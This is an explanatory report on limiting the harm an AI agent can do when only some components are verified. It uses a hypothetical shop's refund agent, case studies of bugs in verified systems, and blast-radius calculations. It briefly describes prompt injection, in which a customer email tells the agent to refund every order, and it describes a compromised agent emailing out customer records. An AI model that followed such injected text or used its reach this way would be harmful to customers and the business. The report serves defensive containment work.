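# Limiting the damage an AI agent system can do when only some of its components are verified

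## The parts of an agent system and what "verified" means

An AI agent system consists of a language model and the software, tools and credentials through which it acts. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to a person, an agent system can also send messages, change records and move money. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model carries it out by calling tools in a loop. Engineers can test, audit and sometimes prove correct much of the software, but nobody can yet do the same for the model. Containment means arranging the other parts so that a failure of the model does limited harm.

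A hypothetical online shop uses an agent system to answer customers. The agent reads customer email, looks up orders in 50,000 customer records, sends replies and requests refunds. Currently, 2,000 of the shop's orders qualify for a refund.

### The components

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. On its own, the model can only produce text.

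The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. When a customer writes to the shop about a broken kettle, the harness places the email in the model's input, and the model produces text that names the refund tool and an order number. The harness then calls the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. Larger harnesses do more. *Schwarz* (2026), a paper on using agents to verify programs, adopts a division into seven layers, which include input management, logging and access rules.

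Tools are the functions that the harness can call, such as "find this order" or "send this message". Many of them need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as authority to act. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations it permits. The model seldom needs to see the credentials. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), written for the hosting company Vercel, gives the example of a tool that runs database queries for the agent while the database password stays in the harness.

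A sandbox uses operating system features or a virtual machine to restrict which files, networks and other programs the software inside it can reach. It matters most when the model writes programs that the harness runs, since those programs can do anything their programming language allows. Policy code, which is simpler, compares each request with a fixed rule and refuses any that break it. For example, the shop's refund engine contains policy code that limits refunds to €100 per order. The system also uses outside services, here an email provider and a payment provider, which other companies run and the shop cannot inspect.

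Tools and credentials together give an agent its capabilities. A capability is a permission or means to cause a particular effect, such as sending email, not the model's level of skill. The word has an older, narrower meaning in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder used it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access to one named object.

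### Four kinds of evidence

A verified component is one for which somebody has evidence that it meets a stated property under stated assumptions. A buyer who knows only that a component is "verified" still needs to know which property, which assumptions and, most importantly, what kind of evidence, because proof, testing and audit rule out quite different things.

A proof is a mathematical argument, usually one that a computer has checked, that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general form as

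∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)),

where f is the component, X the set of admissible inputs and ψ the property. For the refund engine, X contains every refund request that anyone could submit, and ψ is the condition that total payments on an order stay at or below €100. The proof rules out all violations in that range, including those that no engineer has imagined, though it leaves its own assumptions unproved.

A test rules out failure only on the inputs tried. If those inputs are sampled at random, a run of successes also gives a statistical bound on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate lies below 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. If the shop tries 1,000 randomly chosen emails and sees no failure, the true rate could still be as high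 as 0.37% at 95% confidence. The bound holds only while future emails resemble the sample, and a fraudster has good reason to write one that doesn't.

In an audit, a person examines a component's code, its configuration or how a team operates it. This rules out the faults that the auditor looked for and would have recognised. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) points out that commonly used sandboxes rest on this kind of evidence, not on proof. It cites a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system beneath many sandboxes, that allowed a program to gain higher privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

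A supplier's declaration is a statement by the maker or seller that the component has some property. By itself, it establishes who made the promise but rules out no faults, so a component backed only by a declaration does not count as verified. A declaration is stronger evidence when the buyer can repeat the check. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) proposes that a language model's documentation include a computed figure for how often the model gives risky answers, which anyone with the model's weights could recompute.

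Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the range of cases they cover. Empirical guarantees cover a finite set of tested cases, distributional ones cover an assumed spread of inputs, and universal ones cover every possible input. The ranking doesn't consider how important the guaranteed property is, so a universal proof of a trivial property may be worth less than a few hundred well-chosen tests of an important one.

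### Why the model resists proof

To prove that a system has a property, one must first state the property. "Pays at most €100 per order" takes one line of code, but "treats customers fairly" can't be written that way. Wadhwa and colleagues make the same point about harmfulness, which has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation uses some fixed checker instead and its results hold only relative to that checker. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that developers can specify a narrow target explicitly, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions, but that success on narrow targets does not establish a general guarantee.

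Size is the next obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an annual competition that shows the state of the art in verification tools, still describes the verification of neural networks as "an open problem". The largest network among the scored benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model with 70 billion is about 500 times larger. The benchmark for vision transformers, image-processing relatives of today's language models, uses networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The properties checked are also modest. Most concern small changes to a single input, such as whether slightly altering the pixels of one picture can change its label. Vorobyov and Ilyushin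 note that even this kind of question is NP-complete for a common class of networks. In practice, this means that a tool guaranteed to reach an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Verification of language models themselves has produced only narrow results. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports one verified behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The verification applied to a specially constructed artifact, not to the mechanism the original model had learned.

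BEAVER, a tool built by Wadhwa and colleagues, goes further on a narrower question. It bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes an automatic checker. It explores the tree of possible answers, starting with the most probable. The total probability of finished answers that pass gives a lower bound, and adding the probability of every unresolved branch gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds narrows as the search continues. The team tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and it took about two minutes per prompt. On 300 prompts built to provoke toxic text, it established that 279 had a more than 10% chance of producing a toxic answer from one 70-billion-parameter model. No sampling run using the same amount of computation found nearly as many. But the answers were at most 32 tokens long, roughly two dozen words, and the bounds hold only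 for the prompts examined, so they don't cover the new emails the shop's agent will have to handle.

Verification also has theoretical limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that when a language model is coupled to a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a practical general method for such problems. Similar limits apply to ordinary programs, including policy code. Policy code is still easier to verify because a programmer can keep it short and make its rule explicit, whereas training produces a model's parameters with no statement of what each is for.

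Moon and Varshney therefore prove a property of the code around the model, not of the model itself. Their proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action. They show that whatever action it returns, PocketFlow, a small agent framework, allows only the effects that its policy permits. The proof covers only actions, so it does not establish whether the model tells a customer the truth.

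### The shop's evidence

The shop's system includes all these cases. Its harness has passed tests, its email connector (the program that fetches and sends messages) has passed an audit, and a proof covers the refund engine. The payment token, the credential the system uses to instruct the payment provider, came from the supplier with a description of its scope that nobody at the shop has checked.

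| Component | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | None; unverified | None is safe, so any output is possible |
| Harness | Test, on sample requests | Live requests resemble the samples |
| Refund engine | Proof that it never pays more than €100 per order | Every refund goes through the engine, and the order records are correct |
| Email connector | Audit | The auditor missed nothing serious, and the code has not changed since |
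| Payment token | Supplier's declaration; scope unchecked | The token permits refunds and nothing else |

### Boundaries and what a guarantee relies on

A trust boundary separates components that exchange data or requests but that the designers trust to different degrees, such as the audited email connector and the tested harness. A split trust boundary has verified components on one side and unverified ones on the other, like the boundary between the model and the refund engine. The model sends refund requests across this boundary, and the engine sends back its answers.

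The harness also passes customers' words to the model, which exposes the system to prompt injection, the best-known weakness of agent systems. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. For example, a customer might write in the middle of a complaint that the support system must now refund every order on the account. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of placing boundaries to the fact that one component both takes in untrusted content and decides on the next action.

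The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone has verified it. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily reliable. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term somewhat more narrowly, as the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. A note in ATIS's telecommunications glossary, under its own entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, adds that enforcement depends on protecting those mechanisms from tampering and on someone entering the right settings. For example, if someone mistypes a refund limit as €1,000, even a flawless refund engine will allow refunds of that size.

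Each guarantee has its own trusted computing base. For "no order receives more than €100 from the refund engine", the base includes the engine, the proof checker, the compiler, the machine that runs the engine and the record of earlier payments. It excludes the model because the guarantee holds whatever the model produces. For "only customers with a genuine complaint receive a refund", the base includes the model because the shop relies on the model's reading of each email.

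This explains why researchers seem to disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues treat it as a central part of that base in agent systems and regard this as the basic problem, because a guard that refuses wrongly authorised requests 99% of the time still lets 1% through. Moon and Varshney leave the model out of their trusted base, which includes the written policy, the proof checker and compiler, and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the interface they modelled. Both are right about the guarantees they have in mind. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) divides such a list into two parts. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but applying the theorem to a deployed system requires further assumptions that people must state and defend.

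### Likelihood and damage

How much a shop should worry about its agent depends on how often a component fails and how much harm each failure does. Training a model to refuse bad requests affects how often it fails. Nazeri and colleagues observe that such training greatly reduces undesired outputs but cannot eliminate them or provide a guarantee. If better training cuts the share of malicious emails that fool the shop's model from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, an email that does fool it can still cause all the harm it could have caused before.

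A component's blast radius is the harm it could do through everything it can reach if it failed or an attacker took it over. Designers can shrink the blast radius without making the model any more reliable, and the limits they set don't depend on estimates of how likely the component is to fail. This matters because an attacker can write to the shop repeatedly until something works, so any measured failure rate is a poor forecast.

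Saltzer and Schroeder described this idea in a 1975 paper as least privilege, one of their eight design principles for protecting information. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. By that standard the shop has already granted too much access, because an agent that answers one customer at a time doesn't need to reach the other 49,999 records.

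## What checking one component does and does not guarantee

The shop's refund engine has a proof behind it, but it works on order numbers and amounts that other components supply. Every proof about such a component has the form

A ⇒ P,

where A is a list of assumptions and P is the property. If the assumptions hold, the property holds. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, surveyed more than 30 verified systems in everyday use and describe every success in verification as relative to a specification and a set of hypotheses. The specification may fail to express what its writers wanted, and the hypotheses may be false. For example, a program with a correctness proof can still fail if the compiler translates it wrongly. The survey therefore never calls a program "bug-free".

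If assumption A is false, the theorem "If A, then P" is still true, but it no longer gives any information about P. The refund engine might keep to its €100 limit by luck or might pay ten times as much, and the shop would get no warning from the proof.

Proofs about separate components can sometimes be joined. If an engineer proves that the harness guarantees exactly what the engine's proof assumes about incoming requests, the two proofs combine into one that needs only the harness's assumptions and whatever else the engine relies on. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) builds a case for verified software on this fact. De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, a programming language also used to write computer-checked proofs, argues that most bugs arise where components meet, and that components proved against a shared specification fit together by construction.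 This is correct under its own conditions, but an agent system doesn't meet them. Nobody has a proof about what the language model will output, so at a split trust boundary engineers must make the verified component's assumption true in some other way.

### Proved, enforced or believed

An assumption is proved if someone has shown that the component on the other side always satisfies it. It is enforced if a program checks it each time data arrives and rejects any data that violates it. Otherwise it is only believed, perhaps on good grounds such as long experience or a supplier's documentation.

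Suppose the shop's model submits a refund request with a false order number. It may have misread an email, made up the number or followed a prompt injection.

The engine can look up the order number in the order records and refuse the request if no order matches. Engineers cannot prove that the model will only produce real order numbers, but they don't need to, because the engine rejects any that don't exist.

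If the order number belongs to another customer, the lookup succeeds and the engine pays up to €100 on that order. The theorem still holds because it limits only the amount paid per order, not who can request the payment. The shop could add a rule that the order must belong to the customer who wrote in, but the engine would then depend on the harness to pass it the right customer account, and the shop has only tested the harness, not verified it. Enforcing one assumption often means relying on another, smaller one. Ensuring that one customer's address never reaches another customer would need a different kind of guarantee, one about information flow.

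The worst case is an order number that the shop's programs interpret in two ways. Suppose the order database treats 1042 and 01042 as the same order, but the record of past payments stores them separately. After paying €100 on 1042, the engine receives a request for 01042, finds no earlier payment and pays another €100, so one order has received €200. The proof is correct, but it assumed that the order records were correct, which nobody at the shop had verified. The engine could enforce this assumption by converting every order number to one standard form before looking anything up.

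Enforcement works only for things a program can observe. The engine can compare an order number with a database, but it cannot check whether the customer's kettle was broken.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined whether such beliefs hold in practice, using three research prototypes with computer-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. IronFleet (34,000 lines of code) and Verdi (54,000) contain protocols that let servers agree on a single order of operations. Chapar (20,000) provides the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

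Verified code of this kind cannot send a message or write to a disk by itself. It calls a thin layer of ordinary code, the shim layer, which calls the operating system. The proof contains a description of how the shim layer behaves, and the developers have to make the shim layer match it.

The researchers read the source code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found and hypothesized which ones might fail. They also ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or distorted inputs. Theirs disturbed the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work, which included a deliberate search for errors in the protocols themselves.

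| System | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Of the 11, five involved communication, three involved writing to disk or recovering from it, and three involved limits on memory or message size. For instance, Chapar's developers had proved their algorithm correct for a reliable network, but their servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could prevent a server from ever showing later updates.

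One Verdi bug resembles prompt injection. The shim layer separated commands by spaces and line breaks but did not stop clients from putting those characters in their data, so the server could read one client's request as several commands. Verdi's developers could fix this by sending the length of each item before the item itself, but engineers have no equally dependable way to mark part of a language model's input as data.

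Another Verdi bug occurred in code that a tool generated from the verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs because the memory limit comes from the software that runs the code.

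The specification bugs left the proofs valid but less useful than they appeared. IronFleet's specification did not require each client request to take effect only once. The program did remove duplicates, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable that feature. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not regard it as a bug, since their definition of correctness left duplicates to the application, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. The refund engine has the same gap. If the harness gets no answer to a €40 refund request and sends it again, the engine may pay €40 twice. The total of €80 is within the limit, so the theorem holds even though the shop has lost €40. In Chapar, the specification bug was a check in an example client program that could never fail because it tested a condition already known to be true.

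All three tool bugs were in IronFleet's verification software. The software shipped with a prover (the program that searches for a proof) and incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The tool that ran the prover read only the first message in the prover's output and missed a later one reporting the crash. The tool could therefore declare any program verified, even one that asserted something false. Interrupting verification on Linux or macOS also produced a report of no errors.

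### A verified compiler and a verified compression library

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues present Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler behind it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tried.

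One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith exposed six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code because of its front end, the part that first reads and interprets the program, which had no proof. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had expected a separate program, the assembler, to reject any number that was too large, which it did. The researchers then tested CompCert for about six CPU-years without finding any of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

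A more recent example comes from lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, together with proofs. In April 2026 its main theorem was, in simplified notation,

size(d) < 2³⁰ bytes ⇒ decompress(compress(d)) = d.

A theorem about lean-zip guarantees that any data smaller than about a gigabyte survives compression and decompression unchanged. The theorem does not cover files that lean-zip's compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged archive or one that an attacker has made.

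That month kirancodes reported, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, that an AI agent had tested the library by running 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. The tester had first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be proved. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code but had found two flaws elsewhere.

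One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The code tried to allocate as much memory as the file's header specified without checking that number against the file's actual size, so a tiny file could crash the program. Nobody had written a theorem about this part, but kirancodes, who knew the project well enough to test it, mistakenly listed archive handling as verified code when describing the test setup.

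The other flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. If a program requested an extremely large amount of memory, the calculation of the buffer's size overflowed, and the runtime set aside far too little space. Data written to the buffer could then overwrite other memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that point, so any compiled Lean program could contain it, whatever its developers had proved.

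On 14 April, Lean's developers released a fix for the runtime in version 4.29.1 and in the older 4.28 line (Lean, 2026). They corrected the faulty function and added checks so that similar overflows would stop the program instead of corrupting memory. The fix doesn't add the comparison missing from lean-zip's archive reader, and kirancodes mentions no repair to that code. By June, Lean was presenting a revised theorem that replaces a fixed limit in the proof with a maximum output size that the caller passes to the program, and the data must fit within that maximum.

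The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it is not entirely due to the proofs, because Lean's design prevents most such errors in any program written in it, with or without theorems. The tools used were also designed to detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour, so their lack of findings is weaker evidence about whether the library could silently return the wrong data.

### A flaw beneath the proofs

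Lean itself is part of the trusted computing base for any theorem checked with it. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, showed how one flaw could produce a false proof of the theorem in a few lines. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Someone could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

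The kernel, the small program that checks each step of a Lean proof, was not at fault. The false proof relied on an optional command that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included the extra axiom. Users of IronFleet's broken tool had no comparable warning.

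Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the flaw about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days. The flaw affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix first appeared in 4.34.0-rc1. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, now lists 4.36.0 as the latest stable version, so teams that keep Lean up to date have the fix.

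Several independent kernels exist, including two written in Rust and one in Lean, and checking a proof with more than one guards against an error in any single kernel. This would not have helped much here, because each kernel would still have had to accept the compiler's answer as an axiom. A buyer who receives a proof of the refund engine should therefore ask for its list of axioms as well as confirmation that it passed.

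### Why failures might gather at the boundary

Together these cases suggest that once engineers have verified a component, the remaining failures occur mostly where it meets everything else. The argument runs as follows:

1. A verified component does something its users don't want only if an assumption is false, the specification leaves out something they care about, or the tools have accepted a bad proof.
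2. At a split trust boundary, some of the assumptions are about the unverified side.
3. No proof covers that side, so each of these assumptions is either enforced or believed.
4. What developers believe about the other side is often wrong.
5. The remaining failures therefore gather at the boundary.

The first premise follows from what a proof is. Fonseca and colleagues explain it as redundancy. A verified component can violate its property only if its developers make one mistake in the program and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide the first, whereas in ordinary code one mistake is enough. The next two premises describe how the system is built. The fourth is an empirical claim, supported mainly by the three systems studied in 2017 together with CompCert and lean-zip.

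Sixteen bugs is a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues, who call their subjects research prototypes, advise care in generalising from it. Each system had its own custom shim layer, and some of the errors, such as assuming that a whole request always arrives at once, are ones that a product with many users would probably reveal quickly. Prototypes may therefore exaggerate how bad such layers are. CompCert, a compiler in real use, shows a similar pattern, which eases this concern somewhat. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the 2017 paper, adds FSCQ, a verified file system with bugs in its unverified connecting code. But these examples are not a random sample, and the figure of 11 bugs out of 16 is weak evidence of what share to expect in another system.

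The researchers also deliberately looked for bugs at the boundary by listing assumptions and trying to break them. This weakens the evidence about where most bugs are, but it has less effect on the finding that the verified protocols had none, because the team searched for those too. The compiler study is a useful comparison because Csmith had been tuned to find errors in the middle stages of compilers, which were the proved stages in CompCert, and the errors it found in CompCert were elsewhere. The agent that tested lean-zip had no theorems to guide it towards the unproved parts, and both bugs it found were also outside the proofs.

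The objection about scope is harder to answer, because Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Their study therefore cannot establish their conclusion that the bugs occur at the interface rather than in the rest of the system. They acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs in the parts they excluded. The exclusion matters because the flaw in the Lean runtime was in general-purpose code well below the application, not in connecting code that lean-zip's developers had written. Proofs can cover lower layers, as with the verified operating system kernel seL4, but most systems run on software without them. The evidence supports a broader conclusion, that failures occur in whatever the proof relies on but does not cover. The interface is a good place to look first because it is small, typically a few hundred lines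 in the systems of 2017, and because its developers wrote it for one purpose and few other people have used it.

Even then, the conclusion covers only cases where a verified component fails to do its job, so it doesn't cover a refund paid because the model misread a complaint.

### What verification achieved

To see what verification had prevented, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four established distributed systems without proofs. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The three verified prototypes had no protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, since the established systems had far more features, large teams and many users. Twelve protocol bugs in four heavily used systems is not a high rate, so finding none in three small prototypes is weaker evidence for verification than the contrast suggests.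 CompCert provides stronger evidence because the same tool, Csmith, tested both it and its unverified rivals. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

On whether the verified code contained undiscovered bugs, the answer in the MIT notes is "Maybe, we just don't know", because the provers are complex and the proof assistant behind Verdi and Chapar rests on an unproved core. Still, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs. This fits the idea that extending the proof to more components removes errors, but one system is not enough to confirm it.

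Verification also greatly reduces what needs testing. Fonseca and colleagues turned their findings into a set of tools called PK, which tests the surroundings of verified code and leaves the code itself alone. It has three main parts:

- **Tests of the shim layer.** Small programs connect directly to Verdi's shim layer and check the properties the proof assumes, such as whether messages arrive intact. A fuzzer meanwhile produces the awkward events that an operating system permits, including repeated messages, half-finished disk writes and unexpected errors.
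- **Tests of the specification.** A tool disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For the three IronFleet functions tried, finding the missing rule about duplicates took on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts.
- **Tests of the verifier.** The tools give the verifier programs that ought to fail and check that it rejects them.

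PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the memory exhaustion in Verdi, the faulty check in Chapar's client program and the false report after an interruption. The same researchers had found all 16 bugs, so the score measures how well the tools find known kinds of bugs, not how many they would catch in a new system.

The shop could test its refund engine the same way in an afternoon or two. Its engineers would send the same request twice, drop the engine's reply, write one order number in several formats and enter a damaged payment record. They would also delete the line that enforces the €100 limit and check that the proof then fails. If it still passed, the proof did not depend on that line, and they would need to find out what it did establish.

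The method is less useful on the model's side of the boundary. A fuzzer can imitate a network because documentation describes what a network may do to a message, whereas a language model may produce any text. The MIT notes recommend narrowing the interface so that the verified side depends on simpler assumptions. This suits the shop, because an engine that accepts only an order number and an amount can check both before it pays.

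## How to define and measure blast radius

The refund engine checks the order number and amount, then pays any request that passes both checks. An attacker who controls the shop's model can therefore request valid refunds for one order after another. To measure the blast radius, the shop has to list every effect the model can cause, including those that other programs carry out at its request, and work out what they would cost.

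### Attack surface, likelihood, blast radius and risk

The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can influence a component. For the shop's model, it includes customer email and any order notes customers can edit. Likelihood is how often the component fails or is compromised. Blast radius is the harm that could result when that happens. Total risk combines likelihood and blast radius.

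The shop can change its attack surface, the likelihood of a successful attack and the blast radius separately. If it stops passing order notes to the model, the attack surface shrinks. Better training lowers the likelihood. Neither step changes what a successful attacker could do. Lowering the refund cap from €100 to €50 halves the refund part of the blast radius without changing the attack surface or the likelihood.

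Recent definitions add a stopping point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a person or system must make a new authorization decision. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, distinguishes the "reachable surface" (the data, systems, actions and destinations open to the agent), the "effective blast radius" (the harm still possible after controls are applied) and the "maximum completed effect" (the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision). Suppose the shop required a person to approve every refund after the fiftieth in a day. All 2,000 eligible orders would stay on the reachable surface, but the agent could refund at most 50 × €100 = €5,000 a day without a second decision.

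Only limits that software enforces count when measuring blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce what the agent can do, because it still has the same credentials after reading the warning.

### Permission and authority

The model has no password for the payment provider and cannot contact it. Its only direct action is to pass text to the harness, so a list of the model's own access rights would make it look almost harmless.

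Such an inventory misses the effects a program can cause through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, whether directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a protected file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives the same example for writing, where Bob can change the file as long as Alice writes whatever he asks her to. The shop's model is in Bob's position, and the refund engine is in Alice's.

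Alan Karp, a contributor to *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the two words, gives a more familiar example. Only the administrator and the web server may read the file that holds a home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor, so the permissions alone don't make it a safe place for secrets. Karp also notes that authority can change while permissions stay the same, because it depends on how the other program behaves. If the shop's engineers release a new refund engine with a cap of €200, they double the model's authority over money without changing its permissions.

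Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. For containment, least authority is the useful reading, because the shop's model already has about as little permission as a program can have.

In this report, a component's declared reach is the set of effects it can cause according to design documents and policies. Its effective reach is the set it can actually cause, directly or through other components that act for it. Recent work on agents makes similar distinctions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the pairs of operation and resource that it can cause the system to carry out, either directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. *CreepScope* (2026) separates explicitly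 granted authority from the authority an agent can reach through active credentials. However, its simulator contains no credentials or delegation paths, so the two sets are identical there and its experiments don't show how much they differ in practice.

### Computing effective reach

Exact authority is hard to compute because it depends on what every program along the way will do. Miller's solution is to compute something larger that is certain to contain it. For eventual authority (EA), the behaviour-based bound (BA) and the topology-based bound (TA),

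EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

The topology-based bound assumes that every program could do anything its connections allow. It needs only a map of what can reach what, and Miller considers it easy to compute. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave. A component cannot cause an effect that is missing from either bound, but it may or may not be able to cause one that is included. Bounds computed from permissions can miss effects that a component can cause, because they can leave out Bob's route through Alice. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for these notions, which Miller had stated informally.

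To apply this to an agent system, draw a graph with a node for each component, credential and service. Draw an arrow from u to v if u can make v act or can use v. Write D(v) for the effects that v can cause directly. The topology-based bound on the effective reach of the model m is then

Reach(m) = ⋃ D(v), taken over m itself and every v that a path of arrows connects to m.

A standard graph search finds every such v and visits each node and arrow once, so it is quick even for a large system. Drawing all the arrows takes much longer. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to groups of agents, where an agent's "effective autonomy" contains its own actions and those of every agent it can influence.

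The search gives three main results for the shop. The third column assumes that each component does whatever the previous one asks. The fourth column uses the shop's evidence about its components.

| Effect | Path from the model | Limit from the graph alone | Limit from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | Harness, refund engine, payment token, payment provider | Whatever the token permits | €100 per order, by proof |
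| Reading customer records | Harness, order lookup, order database | All 50,000 records | All 50,000 records |
| Sending email | Harness, email connector, email provider | Any text to any address | Any text to any address |

The proof about the refund engine reduces the possible loss from whatever the payment token permits to a sum the shop can calculate. The audit of the email connector doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the auditor looked for faults in the program, and a connector with no faults can still send any message to anyone. The refund limit also holds only if every path in the graph from the model to the payment token goes through the engine. If the harness can read the token, the graph has an arrow directly from the harness to the token, and the €100 proof no longer limits what the model can reach.

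The arrows show who can make whom act, not where information comes from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs, a delegation graph that records how authority passes from users to agents and tools, and a provenance graph that records where content originated and where it can flow. A designer can trace information back from the model to the customer's email and the order notes to find the attack surface, and follow authority forward from the model to find the blast radius. Tools belong in both graphs. The order lookup, for example, runs when the model calls it and returns text that a customer may have written.

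A result from Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) is a good reason to base the estimate on reach rather than on a forecast of the model's behaviour. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, they prove a limit on prediction much like Franco and Gershenson's and conclude that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand. For example, an agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links, depending on what the email contains. Their proof is about what an agent will attempt. A reach calculation assumes the agent may attempt anything and uses a graph search to find what the rest of the system would carry out, so it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour.

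The calculation also covers only effects that travel through permitted connections. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, in which programs pass information by indirect means such as the timing of their work.

### €200,000 and 50,000 records

The proof limits what the engine pays on one order but not the number of orders. With 2,000 eligible orders, a model under an attacker's control could cause refunds of

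2,000 × €100 = €200,000.

This assumes that the engine rejects orders that don't qualify. If it relies on the model to judge eligibility, the multiplier is the number of orders on file, and the total is far higher. The figure also changes from day to day as orders become eligible or lapse, so the shop should recompute it or use the highest number of eligible orders it expects.

The customer records need a different calculation. Reading a record changes nothing, but an agent that can also send email can copy the record into a message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states the general rule that a read-only credential limits what a process can change but not what it can disclose, because anything it can read may also leave through the model's output. The shop's agent can read 50,000 records and email anyone, so all 50,000 are within its blast radius.

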